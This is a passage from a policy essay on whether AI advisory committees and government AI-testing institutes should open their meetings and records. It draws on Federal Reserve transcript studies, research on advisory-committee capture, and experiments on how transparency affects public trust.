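Investors and businesses that build on frontier models also have an interest in these records. Protect Democracy's complaint noted that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Their investors would want to know whether the government had found a problem that could delay an important product, which is a realistic financial risk after the June suspension of two Anthropic models.

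AI companies have some reason to fear that rivals would request their records, because businesses use FOIA heavily. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, found in *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) that about three-quarters of the requests to the Food and Drug Administration in the year she studied came from commercial requesters. An AI developer could reasonably expect competitors to request CAISI's file on its newest model within days of the release.

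Competitors would most like to see how a model was designed and trained, which is the information the fourth exemption protects best. They would be more likely to get CAISSI's scores, which might help them win customers from a company whose model did badly. Companies will dislike that, but the scores would also help customers choose between models.

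## What openness does to advice and to industry influence

Supporters of closed advisory meetings often argue that advisers speak less frankly when outsiders can listen, while supporters of open meetings argue that industry dominates committees that meet in private. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can hold the same meeting once in public and once in private. The best evidence on frankness comes from one committee, which sets American interest rates. Studies of industry influence cover many more committees but provide weaker evidence.

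### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) normally meets eight times a year, in private. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks all take part, but only twelve of these nineteen people vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes.

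Staff recorded over the tapes, but they had typed up the discussions first and kept copies. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for future meetings. Alan Greenspan, then Fed chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would stop trying out half-formed ideas.

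This was close to an ideal experiment. Members had spoken for years believing their words would stay private, and then learned that the public could read them. The change also came from outside the committee and was not prompted by concern about how its members debated.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the episode to test whether people who care about their reputations disagree less when the public will read the record. Because the committee's formal votes were usually unanimous or nearly so, the test relied on transcripts instead. Meade had read those for 1989 to 1997 and recorded 1,205 occasions on which a member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or argued for a higher or lower rate. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan.

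That supports Greenspan's warning, but simply comparing the years before and after 1993 can't isolate the effect of openness. The economy also changed, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. Either change could have altered the debate.

### More conformity and better preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing members with each other. Newcomers are still building the reputations that veterans have mostly established, so if concern for reputation drives the change, newcomers should react more than veterans in the same meeting, whatever the economy is doing.

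They followed the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993 through the meetings of 1989 to 1997, which gave them 920 observations, each of one member at one meeting. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the language into 40 topics. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, having prepared for weeks. In the second, members discussed what to do about interest rates, and Greenspan usually spoke first.

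The second part changed a great deal:

| Measure, per member, in the policy discussion | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a member with 20 fewer years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | Up 30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | Down 16% | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | Down 29% | Down 52% |
| Numbers cited | Up 45% | Up 78% |

Members talked for longer but interrupted and questioned each other less, as if they were reading from scripts. Some of the average fall in the number of statements may reflect light editing of the transcripts, which the Fed began after 1993 and which may have removed brief interjections. The comparison between newcomers and veterans avoids this problem, and it shows a larger fall.

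Newcomers also stuck to a narrower range of topics in the policy discussion, and their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5% relative to veterans. The evidence that newcomers hid their disagreement is weaker than the evidence that debate became stiffer. The 3.5% result lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the language into 70 topics, and they found no significant gap between newcomers and veterans when they used the hand-coded record of dissent directly.

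The results were more favorable in the discussion of the economy, where newcomers cited about 48% more numbers relative to veterans, referred more to data and raised a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of preparation, since people who expect strangers to read the transcript have a reason to bring evidence.

To find out which effect was stronger, they measured each member's influence by how much colleagues later talked about the topics that member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. They also ran the same tests on a false date, October 1990, and found almost nothing, so the results are less likely to reflect an older trend.

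However, influence on what people talk about is an indirect measure of good advice, because a member can steer the conversation toward a topic and be wrong about it. Hansen and colleagues accept that their results do not show that American monetary policy improved.

### Where the frank talk goes

Members who do not want to disagree on the record can settle their differences before the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and cites formal votes as evidence. Governors dissented 208 times from 1957 to 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993, so the rate fell from more than five a year to one every five years.

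The transcripts cannot be the whole explanation, because the regional presidents faced the same publicity and still dissented 72 times from 1994 to 2013. Governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, and one former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each of them in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. When Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors from their sample, their main results became stronger, so private talks with Greenspan probably do not account for the changes they found.

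AI advisers would find it easier to move their debate elsewhere, because they can use private subgroups, as the drone committee did, and company executives can phone officials directly. If the main meeting were open, members might rehearse what they say there and hold the real debate in private, with no transcript.

Officials can respond to records laws by writing less down. The House of Commons Justice Committee considered this when it reviewed the UK Freedom of Information Act in 2012. Some former ministers and senior officials believed the act had discouraged frank written advice, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that it had. The question is hard to settle because unwritten advice leaves no record for an inquiry to examine. Officials may also avoid writing things down because they fear leaks or because a call is quicker.

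The British information regulator was similarly unconvinced in the ARIA case. Still, the risk is realistic for CAISSI, whose staff have reportedly been asked to report informally to the White House. Requiring officials to record their reasons for a decision would help more here than widening the right to request records.

### How far the deliberative exemption reaches

American law already protects some frank advice. FOIA's fifth exemption lets an agency withhold internal papers that are both predecisional (written before the agency settled the matter) and deliberative (part of the debate over what to do). The agency usually has to release the purely factual parts. Under FOIA's foreseeable-harm rule, it should also be able to explain why releasing a particular draft would make staff less candid.

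FOIA's fifth exemption covers memos and letters within an agency or between agencies. A CAISI employee's draft assessment of a model clearly qualifies. An advisory committee's draft usually does not, because the committee is not an agency and most of its members are outsiders. FACA's duty to publish is subject to FOIA's exemptions. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded in 1988 that the fifth exemption does not generally apply to papers prepared by or for an advisory committee. The exemption can still protect an agency's own privileged papers after the agency shares them with the committee.

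Courts let an agency treat a consultant's report as internal when the consultant works much as an employee would. The Supreme Court limited this practice in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). Several Indian tribes had written to the Interior Department about how to share scarce water, and the department wanted to keep the papers private. The Court held that the exemption for internal documents did not apply because the tribes were arguing for their own interests in competition with other water users.

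An AI developer that sends officials its views on the rules for its own models is in much the same position as the tribes. The fourth exemption protects any trade secrets in its letter, but the company cannot expect the law to protect its candor the way it protects a civil servant's.

It seems sensible to shield staff drafts from disclosure but require openness from outside advisers. Staff who draft an assessment need to be able to make mistakes, and their director is accountable for the final text. Outsiders who advise on policy have no such director, and some of them have money at stake.

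### What carries over to an AI panel

Hansen and colleagues write that the FOMC under Greenspan worked somewhat like an advisory committee with a single decision maker. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) supports the comparison. It reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates has historically passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. The Fed evidence is therefore more relevant to AI panels than it might first appear, although there are also large differences between the Fed and these panels.

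The most important difference is the delay in publication. The FOMC's meetings stayed closed, and the public could read the transcripts five years later. CAISSI is less than five years old, so the same delay would have kept all its transcripts closed so far. If PCAST debates AI risk in an open session, investors and rival companies can react the same day. Immediate publicity might strengthen both the pressure to conform and the incentive to prepare, and a study of delayed transcripts cannot show by how much.

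PCAST's members also differ from the Fed's. The effects were clearest among members with little experience at the Fed, while many PCAST members are technology executives with established reputations. Economic theory suggests that experts who are sure of their own ability may even exaggerate their disagreements in public to look clever. Executives also have worries that central bankers do not, such as being sued over something they say about a model's safety.

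Publicity might make advisers prepare less well. An FOMC member responds to it by studying the economy. A chief executive with a full-time job elsewhere could instead have the company's lawyers and press office write a polished statement, from which officials would learn little beyond the company's public position.

The Fed studies are more useful for deciding how to run a meeting than for deciding whether to open one. Conformity appeared in the part of the meeting where Greenspan spoke first and members had to react to his proposal. The benefits of preparation were clearest in the part where he said little. The two parts differed in other ways, so the order of speaking may not be the cause, but an AI panel could easily have members give their assessments before the chair does.

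The Bank of England treats free debate and prepared statements differently. When Hansen and colleagues wrote, members of its rate-setting committee spent the first day of each meeting in free debate and the second mostly reading prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first.

An AI panel could copy this without the long delay. Members would discuss a question in private, then each give their position and reasons in public before the committee voted. Congress would have to amend FACA to allow this. Committees can already discuss questions privately in subgroups, but doing so doesn't require each member to explain their position.

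### How to measure capture

Capture means the steering of a public body by the industry it advises on or oversees, at the public's expense. To prove it, a researcher would have to show that companies had access, that their access changed the advice, and that the public was worse off as a result. Most research establishes only the first of these. Several kinds of evidence are available, and each can mislead:

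| Evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Many members work for the industry | The industry may employ most of the people who understand the subject |
| The committee often closes its meetings | The members may be discussing real secrets |
| Members with money at stake vote differently from the others | The votes may be unanimous, which hides any difference |
| A proposal disappears between drafts after a company objects | The company may have been right |

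Outsiders would learn little about the NSCAI's first public meeting from its votes, for instance, because the votes were unanimous. They would learn more by comparing drafts, but they would need access to them.

Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, used the first two kinds of evidence to examine how interest group membership, the source of a committee's authority and the closing of meetings were related across federal committees. The committees he called the "worst offenders" were those that Congress and an agency had created jointly, especially some in the Agriculture and Commerce departments.

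The findings concern committees of the late 1990s, so CAISSI's place in the Commerce Department is not evidence against it. Karty warned that the findings might apply only to the preceding six years, when the number of closed meetings had tripled. They are also correlations. Companies on a committee may push for secrecy, or officials may close the meetings of committees that handle company secrets, which would naturally have company members. An earlier version of this work, *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy* (Karty, 2001), described the link between joint creation and special interests as weak.

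Long and Beierle (1999), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act and Public Participation in Environmental Policy*, counted limiting the unbalanced influence of special interests through committees among the law's notable successes. They may well be right, but FACA combines open meetings with published papers and a requirement that committees be balanced, so even a clear success would not show which part was responsible.

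### Who chooses the advisers

Congress can try to prevent capture by reserving seats for different groups. The National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the Environmental Protection Agency, has 15 members. By law, five come from the general public, five from state and local water agencies, and five from private organizations with an active interest in water. In a 2001 article, Steven Balla and John Wright examined the council's appointments from 1995 to 1997 and concluded that the members broadly represented the groups that had taken part in the original debate over the law.

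Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, are more skeptical of reserved seats because an agency head could fill them with people of almost any opinion. One general public seat evidently went to the general counsel of a cast iron manufacturer that had faced several criminal prosecutions for environmental offenses.

Their own study, the largest of its kind, used a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served on federal advisory committees between 1997 and 2017, excluding grant review panels. The researchers could estimate the political views of 1,081 people in the sample from their campaign donations. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, despite the legal duty of balance. The typical gap between an adviser appointed under President Obama and one appointed under George W. Bush was about as wide as that between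 Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The views of Congress made no clear difference.

More than half the sample had not donated enough to be measured, and those people may be less partisan. The study also measures politics, not industry ties. It is still relevant to industry capture because it shows how little the words "fairly balanced" restrain whoever makes the appointments. A president friendly to AI companies can appoint their executives, as PCAST's membership shows, and the public will know their names but can do little about it.

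Feinstein and Hemel also found that political appointees use committees to get around career staff they disagree with. Agencies with liberal workforces held about 14 more policy committee meetings a year under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. The average agency held 24. An administration that distrusted CAISI's staff could similarly ask a panel of outsiders for a different opinion on a model. The public might then see the panel's debate under FACA but not the staff findings the panel was meant to counter.

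### Open meetings or balanced membership

Karty's 2001 thesis is one of the few attempts to separate the effects of openness from those of balanced membership. Using survey data, he found that openness made committees somewhat less effective, while balance made them much more effective. He attributed the effect of balance to credibility, because officials tend to discount advice that looks self-serving and take it more seriously when people with opposing interests have agreed on it.

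This is probably the most useful finding for AI panels, though it rests on surveys that are 25 years old. If the heads of three AI companies told the Commerce Department that a proposed test was too strict, an official would have good reason to question their motives. The same advice would be more persuasive if a consumer group and an independent security researcher had also signed it.

Advisers tend to think their committees are balanced. GAO (1998), the audit office that works for Congress, surveyed committee members and 19 agencies that accounted for about 90% of federal advisory committees. Depending on the question, between 85% and 93% of members said their committee was balanced, had the information it needed and faced no pressure from officials over its advice, according to a GAO official's testimony in July 1998. But people with a seat are likely to think the seats were shared out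 fairly, and a survey of members leaves out anyone who was refused one. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) concluded that additional guidance could help agencies improve committees' independence and balance.

Balance depends on disclosure, because nobody can challenge a one-sided committee without knowing who sits on it, who employs them and what they own. Feinstein and Hemel could do their study only because the government publishes the names and occupations of committee members. For checking balance, a register of interests is more useful than open meetings, and it has little effect on what members are willing to say. Gage (1977) made a related point in *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, soon after FACA passed, that a committee's balance and its members' financial ties matter most when they give their advice in confidence.

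Unlike a register, open meetings let outsiders hear a weak argument and answer it before the committee adopts it. They can also help officials. Feinstein and Hemel describe two studies of the Food and Drug Administration, which often consults outside committees before it approves a drug or medical device. Both found that the agency uses these committees partly for protection, since a committee can publicize the risks of a new drug and share the blame if something goes wrong. One of the studies also found that committees help when the agency lacks the staff or expertise to analyze the data. CAISSI has a small budget and difficult decisions to advise on, so a public panel might help it for the same reasons.

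There is also little sign that FACA has driven officials away from committees. Jay Bybee, a law professor who later became a federal judge, predicted in 1994 that the law's demands would lead presidents to rely on committees less, though he admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. The number of committees has since stayed fairly stable, rising slightly over the two decades to 2017, when there were 1,019. This suggests that officials still find the advice worth the trouble, though it doesn't show how frankly committee members speak.

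For AI, the bigger limitation is that much of the industry's influence occurs outside committees. The leading developers commented privately on the draft review framework, for example, and a self-regulatory organization for the industry could become another way to exert influence. Stricter rules for committees could push more lobbying outside them. Requiring officials to publish the written comments they receive and a log of their meetings with AI companies would reveal this influence better than another open committee session.

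### Who can afford to attend

Lobbyists can go to open meetings too. An AI company can pay someone to attend every session, read every draft and respond within days. A small civil liberties group or a local hospital usually cannot, so the people who use this access may come mostly from the industry that openness was meant to restrain.

FACA does little about this imbalance. According to Feinstein and Hemel, the government spent nearly $54 million on committee members' travel and daily expenses in fiscal year 2017, and about $37 million on their fees. People who only want to watch or comment have no right to such help, even when they have to attend in person, as at the June 2026 meeting of NIST's outside committee.

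The NSCAI's livestreams cost viewers no money, which is a strong argument for making livestreams standard. Influencing an AI panel costs more than watching it, because a group needs someone who understands the tests, has read the papers and can write a useful reply before the members vote. A committee could help by posting its drafts a few weeks ahead, explaining them in plain language and accepting written comments from people who cannot attend. It could also reserve some committee seats for groups with small budgets and pay their expenses, which would give them far more influence than speaking for a few minutes at a meeting.

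## Whether openness raises public trust

Supporters of open meetings and records often also argue that people trust officials more when they can see how officials work. The head of an AI institute who believed this would have a reason to publish the institute's findings even if the law didn't require it. Researchers have tested the claim many times, though mostly on city councils, schools and regulators. On average, openness seems to raise trust a little, but in some experiments it lowered trust sharply.

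### Trust and trustworthiness

In *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) use a common definition of trust: a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because you expect them to behave well. They measure it by asking people whether a public body seems competent, benevolent and honest. A body is trustworthy, as the term is used here, if it actually has those qualities, whether or not people think it does.

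Openness can lower average trust while helping the public judge which offices deserve it. Suppose two offices test AI models in secret, one carefully and one carelessly, and half the public trusts each. Both then publish their work. Trust in the careful office rises to 60%, and trust in the careless one falls to 30%. Average trust drops from 50% to 45%, so openness would look like a failure in a survey that reported only the average.

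DemocracySpot's *Between too much and too little* argues that trust in government can be overrated, and that distrust is sometimes the healthiest option, such as when leaders play down a pandemic. It also points out that the separation of powers rests on distrust. FACA's rules on balance and open meetings rest on distrust too, since they would be unnecessary if everyone could rely on officials and their advisers.

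Openness can also lower trust in a trustworthy body if people mistake its honest doubt for incompetence. An ideal experiment would therefore check whether trust rises after good work and falls after bad work, but most of the experiments measure only whether it rises.

### How openness could raise or lower trust

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist, has studied the question more than almost anyone. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, lists four ways that openness could help:

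- Officials make better decisions when others are watching, and people notice the results.
- People consider an open procedure fairer than a secret one.
- They understand the decision and the people who made it better.
- They feel that they can hold officials to account.

The first could work even if hardly anyone reads the documents, because a few experts checking an institute's tests might be enough to keep its staff careful. The other three depend more on what ordinary people see or hear.

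Skeptics reply that people who look inside government see arguments, mistakes and uncertainty, when they may have assumed that the experts agreed. They may also find the material too complex to follow, which is a serious problem with AI evaluations. When Britain's AI Security Institute admitted that it had set up its Zero Energy network incorrectly, a security engineer would probably have read this as candor, but someone else might reasonably have wondered what other mistakes it had made.

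### Dutch and Korean students

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues ran three similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch students read web pages about a city's policy on air pollution, and the Korean students read about their national government's policy on identity theft. A control group in each experiment saw no website. Everyone then rated the government on a five-point scale. These are the differences in perceived competence between the students who read the pages and the control group:

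| What the students read | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of how officials made the decision | −0.10 | −0.93 |
| A balanced account of the policy's good and bad sides | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Good results | +0.08 | +0.30 |
| Bad results | −0.08 | −1.06 |

Only the three declines in Korea differed significantly from the control group. A drop of about one point on a five-point scale is very large for an effect of reading a few pages. Ratings of benevolence and honesty did not change significantly in either country, so disclosing bad results did not clearly make governments seem more honest.

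The researchers suggest that Koreans accept more inequality of power and had thought of their government as nearly all-knowing, so the details disappointed them. This explanation doesn't fit the data very well, because the Korean control groups rated their government's competence at between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5, below the midpoint, before reading anything. The policy and the level of government also differed between the countries, and the researchers mention that the Dutch may be more used to open government.

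The samples were also small. Each Korean experiment compared between 46 and 55 students, all from top universities. The control groups received no information, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of openness from the effect of learning about a policy that students may have thought was bad. If the policy was bad, the Korean students' lower ratings might have been more accurate.

### Showing a regulator's decision

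A later Dutch experiment comes closer to an AI institute's situation. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 adults who broadly matched the Dutch population. Each person read about one of three agencies, which supervise financial markets, schools and health care. The control group read only a general description of the agency. Everyone else read that the agency had caught an organization breaking the rules, given it a year to improve and then punished it. Some also read how the agency had reached the decision, why, or both.

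People who read about the decision trusted the agency more. The effect was small, and the type of information they got accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust (partial eta squared of 0.020). It was clear for the education and health inspectorates, but not statistically significant for the financial regulator.

Only the education inspectorate gained more trust from explaining its reasons than from giving other information. Participants also thought its decision to fine a school was the hardest of the three, perhaps because the fine takes money from pupils. Explaining reasons may matter most when a decision has an obvious downside, as an order delaying a useful AI model would.

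The result for the financial regulator is less encouraging for CAISSI. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what that regulator does, compared with more than half for the other two. The researchers suspect that people find it harder to relate to an agency in an abstract, technical field, and AI testing is at least as technical as financial supervision.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the positive results. Participants read about a punishment, which they generally liked more than a second chance, so some of the extra trust may have been approval of a tough regulator. The research team also included one employee of each of the three agencies, and senior inspectors corrected the texts. The corrections made the texts more realistic, but the agencies presumably had an interest in finding that publicity helps them.

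### Reasons or open debate

An institute can explain a decision without letting the public watch staff make it. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, compared the two approaches by giving people short descriptions of decisions at a school. People were more willing to accept the procedure when they learned the reasoning behind a decision. A careful explanation after a closed meeting worked about as well as full openness. Full openness did better only when the debate was close to ideal, with respectful people giving rational arguments.

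Few committee meetings are like that, and the Federal Reserve's debates became stiffer once members knew the public would read them. If the only aim were public acceptance, the panel could publish good reasons and keep its meetings closed. But a panel serving industry would also want acceptance, and a persuasive explanation written after a closed meeting could help it get that. Open meetings let outsiders check whether the published reasons were the real ones.

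The effect of openness also depends on what is being decided. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness is less effective when officials have to trade human life or well-being against something else. It is more likely to build trust in routine matters such as parks and libraries, according to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). The summary also reports her view that some openness is always better than none, but in her thesis she concludes that openness about life-and-death decisions can sometimes reduce public acceptance. AI bodies deal with many such trade-offs, for example when a model could help both medical researchers and people building weapons.

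De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* describes another experiment, with 1,099 participants, in which actual openness had no direct effect on whether people accepted a decision. People who thought the process was open judged it fairer and accepted the outcome more readily, but they based that impression mostly on cues, such as what outsiders told them. A critic's remark on the news could therefore affect trust in CAISSI more than a hundred pages of published test results would. People could also believe an official who called a closed process transparent.

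### The average across many studies

Wang and Guan (2022), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that openness increased trust in government. The average effect size was 0.13, which is small by social science standards. The effect was weaker for openness about decision-making and for information people received through a computer, and a livestreamed committee meeting would involve both.

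The true average may be lower still. In a thesis reviewing this research, Ripamonti points out that many observational studies measure openness and trust from the same source. A survey respondent who likes the government may rate it as both open and trustworthy, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are more mixed.

Publishing results may raise trust somewhat more than publishing deliberations. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, another meta-analysis, combined 461 estimates from 75 studies of information about how well public services perform. On average, this information improved people's attitudes and their views of the services, and the effects tended to be stronger when a third party provided it. Good news helped more than bad news, which is consistent with the Korean students' ratings.

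These studies cover different countries and questions, so they don't support a precise ranking of openness about decisions, reasons and results. Explaining reasons has the most consistent record, since it seldom did worse than opening the whole process. The effect of publishing results depends heavily on whether the results are good. An institute that published only flattering results would probably gain trust, which is another reason not to judge openness by trust alone.

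### Records laws and leaks

People might value the right to see records even if they never use it. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) describes two survey experiments that tested this by telling some American adults about FOIA or about government data that anyone can already look up. People who learned about FOIA trusted agencies about as much as the control groups did, or slightly less, although the researchers had expected trust to rise.

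This is the most direct evidence on the laws in this dispute, though reading a short description of FOIA is different from living under it for decades. The long record is not encouraging either. Buell (2022) cites surveys in which the share of Americans who trusted their government most of the time fell from 73% in 1958 to 19% in 2015, a period in which Congress passed FOIA, FACA and the Sunshine Act. The laws did not prevent the fall, but wars and scandals could explain it, and trust might have fallen further without the laws.

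Secrecy is risky because documents can leak, as parts of the White House's framework for reviewing AI models did. In a 2019 student thesis, Mackeviciute found that people who learned of a city council's decision through a leak thought the procedure was less fair and the council less trustworthy. Knowing that the council had shared the information voluntarily did not improve people's views of either. Publishing a document may therefore not raise trust in officials, but it avoids the loss of trust from a leak.

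### What people say about AI oversight

Americans currently have little trust in AI companies or in the government's handling of AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that people trusted the federal government to use AI responsibly even less than they trusted AI companies.

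Trust in federal information has also fallen. According to AP-NORC (2026), the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal health care information dropped from 26% in 2024 to 16% in September 2026. Partisan shifts drove the decline. Views of CAISSI's reports might similarly depend on who is president, however good the tests are.

Americans trust some technical agencies. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), people who considered NASA trustworthy outnumbered those who did not by 41 percentage points. The lead was 34 points for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service. Both agencies publish a great deal, but they also produce things that people like or use every day, so openness may have little to do with that trust.

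When pollsters ask who should oversee AI, independent experts come first. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a 2025 Gallup survey about who should test AI systems before release. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. People could choose more than one answer in both surveys:

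| | Should test AI before release (Gallup) | Among the most trusted to regulate AI (Navigator) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 72% | 48% |
| Government | 48% | 33%, for a new federal agency |
| AI companies | 37% | 21% |

In Navigator's poll, 17% trusted none of the options.

British views are similar. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. In a survey by NatCen, a British social research institute, 61% of adults said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could get information on how it makes decisions. That question was about AI systems, not the bodies that test them.

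Surveys on disclosure are mostly about what companies should reveal. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, June 2026) found support for requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, found that 78% favored letting the government audit AI programs already in use, and 74% favored requiring companies to disclose information to the government to help with tests and audits. The government could impose this disclosure requirement and still keep all the information secret.

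Support for disclosure also does not mean that disclosure would increase trust. Many people probably want to see the test results because they distrust the companies, and bad results would confirm their suspicions. The preference for independent experts is more useful to CAISSI. Publishing its reports would not make it independent of the government, but outside experts could check them and say publicly whether they agree. The research on cues and third parties suggests that people would pay more attention to those experts than to CAISSI.

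### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether public trust changes when an AI advisory committee opens its meetings or an AI safety institute releases its records. Pollsters could have roughly tested the effect of CAISI's halt in publishing assessments of American models by asking about both CAISI and Britain's institute, as a comparison, before and after June 2026. But they have mostly asked about "the government" and "AI companies." Many people may not have heard of either institute, so even a good poll might have found no change.

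An inexpensive survey experiment could test whether openness raises trust. Researchers could describe an AI institute to several thousand people, randomly varying whether its testing was careful or careless and how much participants learned about it. Some would read only that the institute had approved a model. Others would also read its reasons, its test results or a transcript of its advisers' debate, and some would hear an independent expert's opinion of the work. If openness helps people judge the institute, trust should rise among those who see careful work and fall among those who see careless work. If trust rises equally in both groups, openness improves the institute's image without helping people judge its work.
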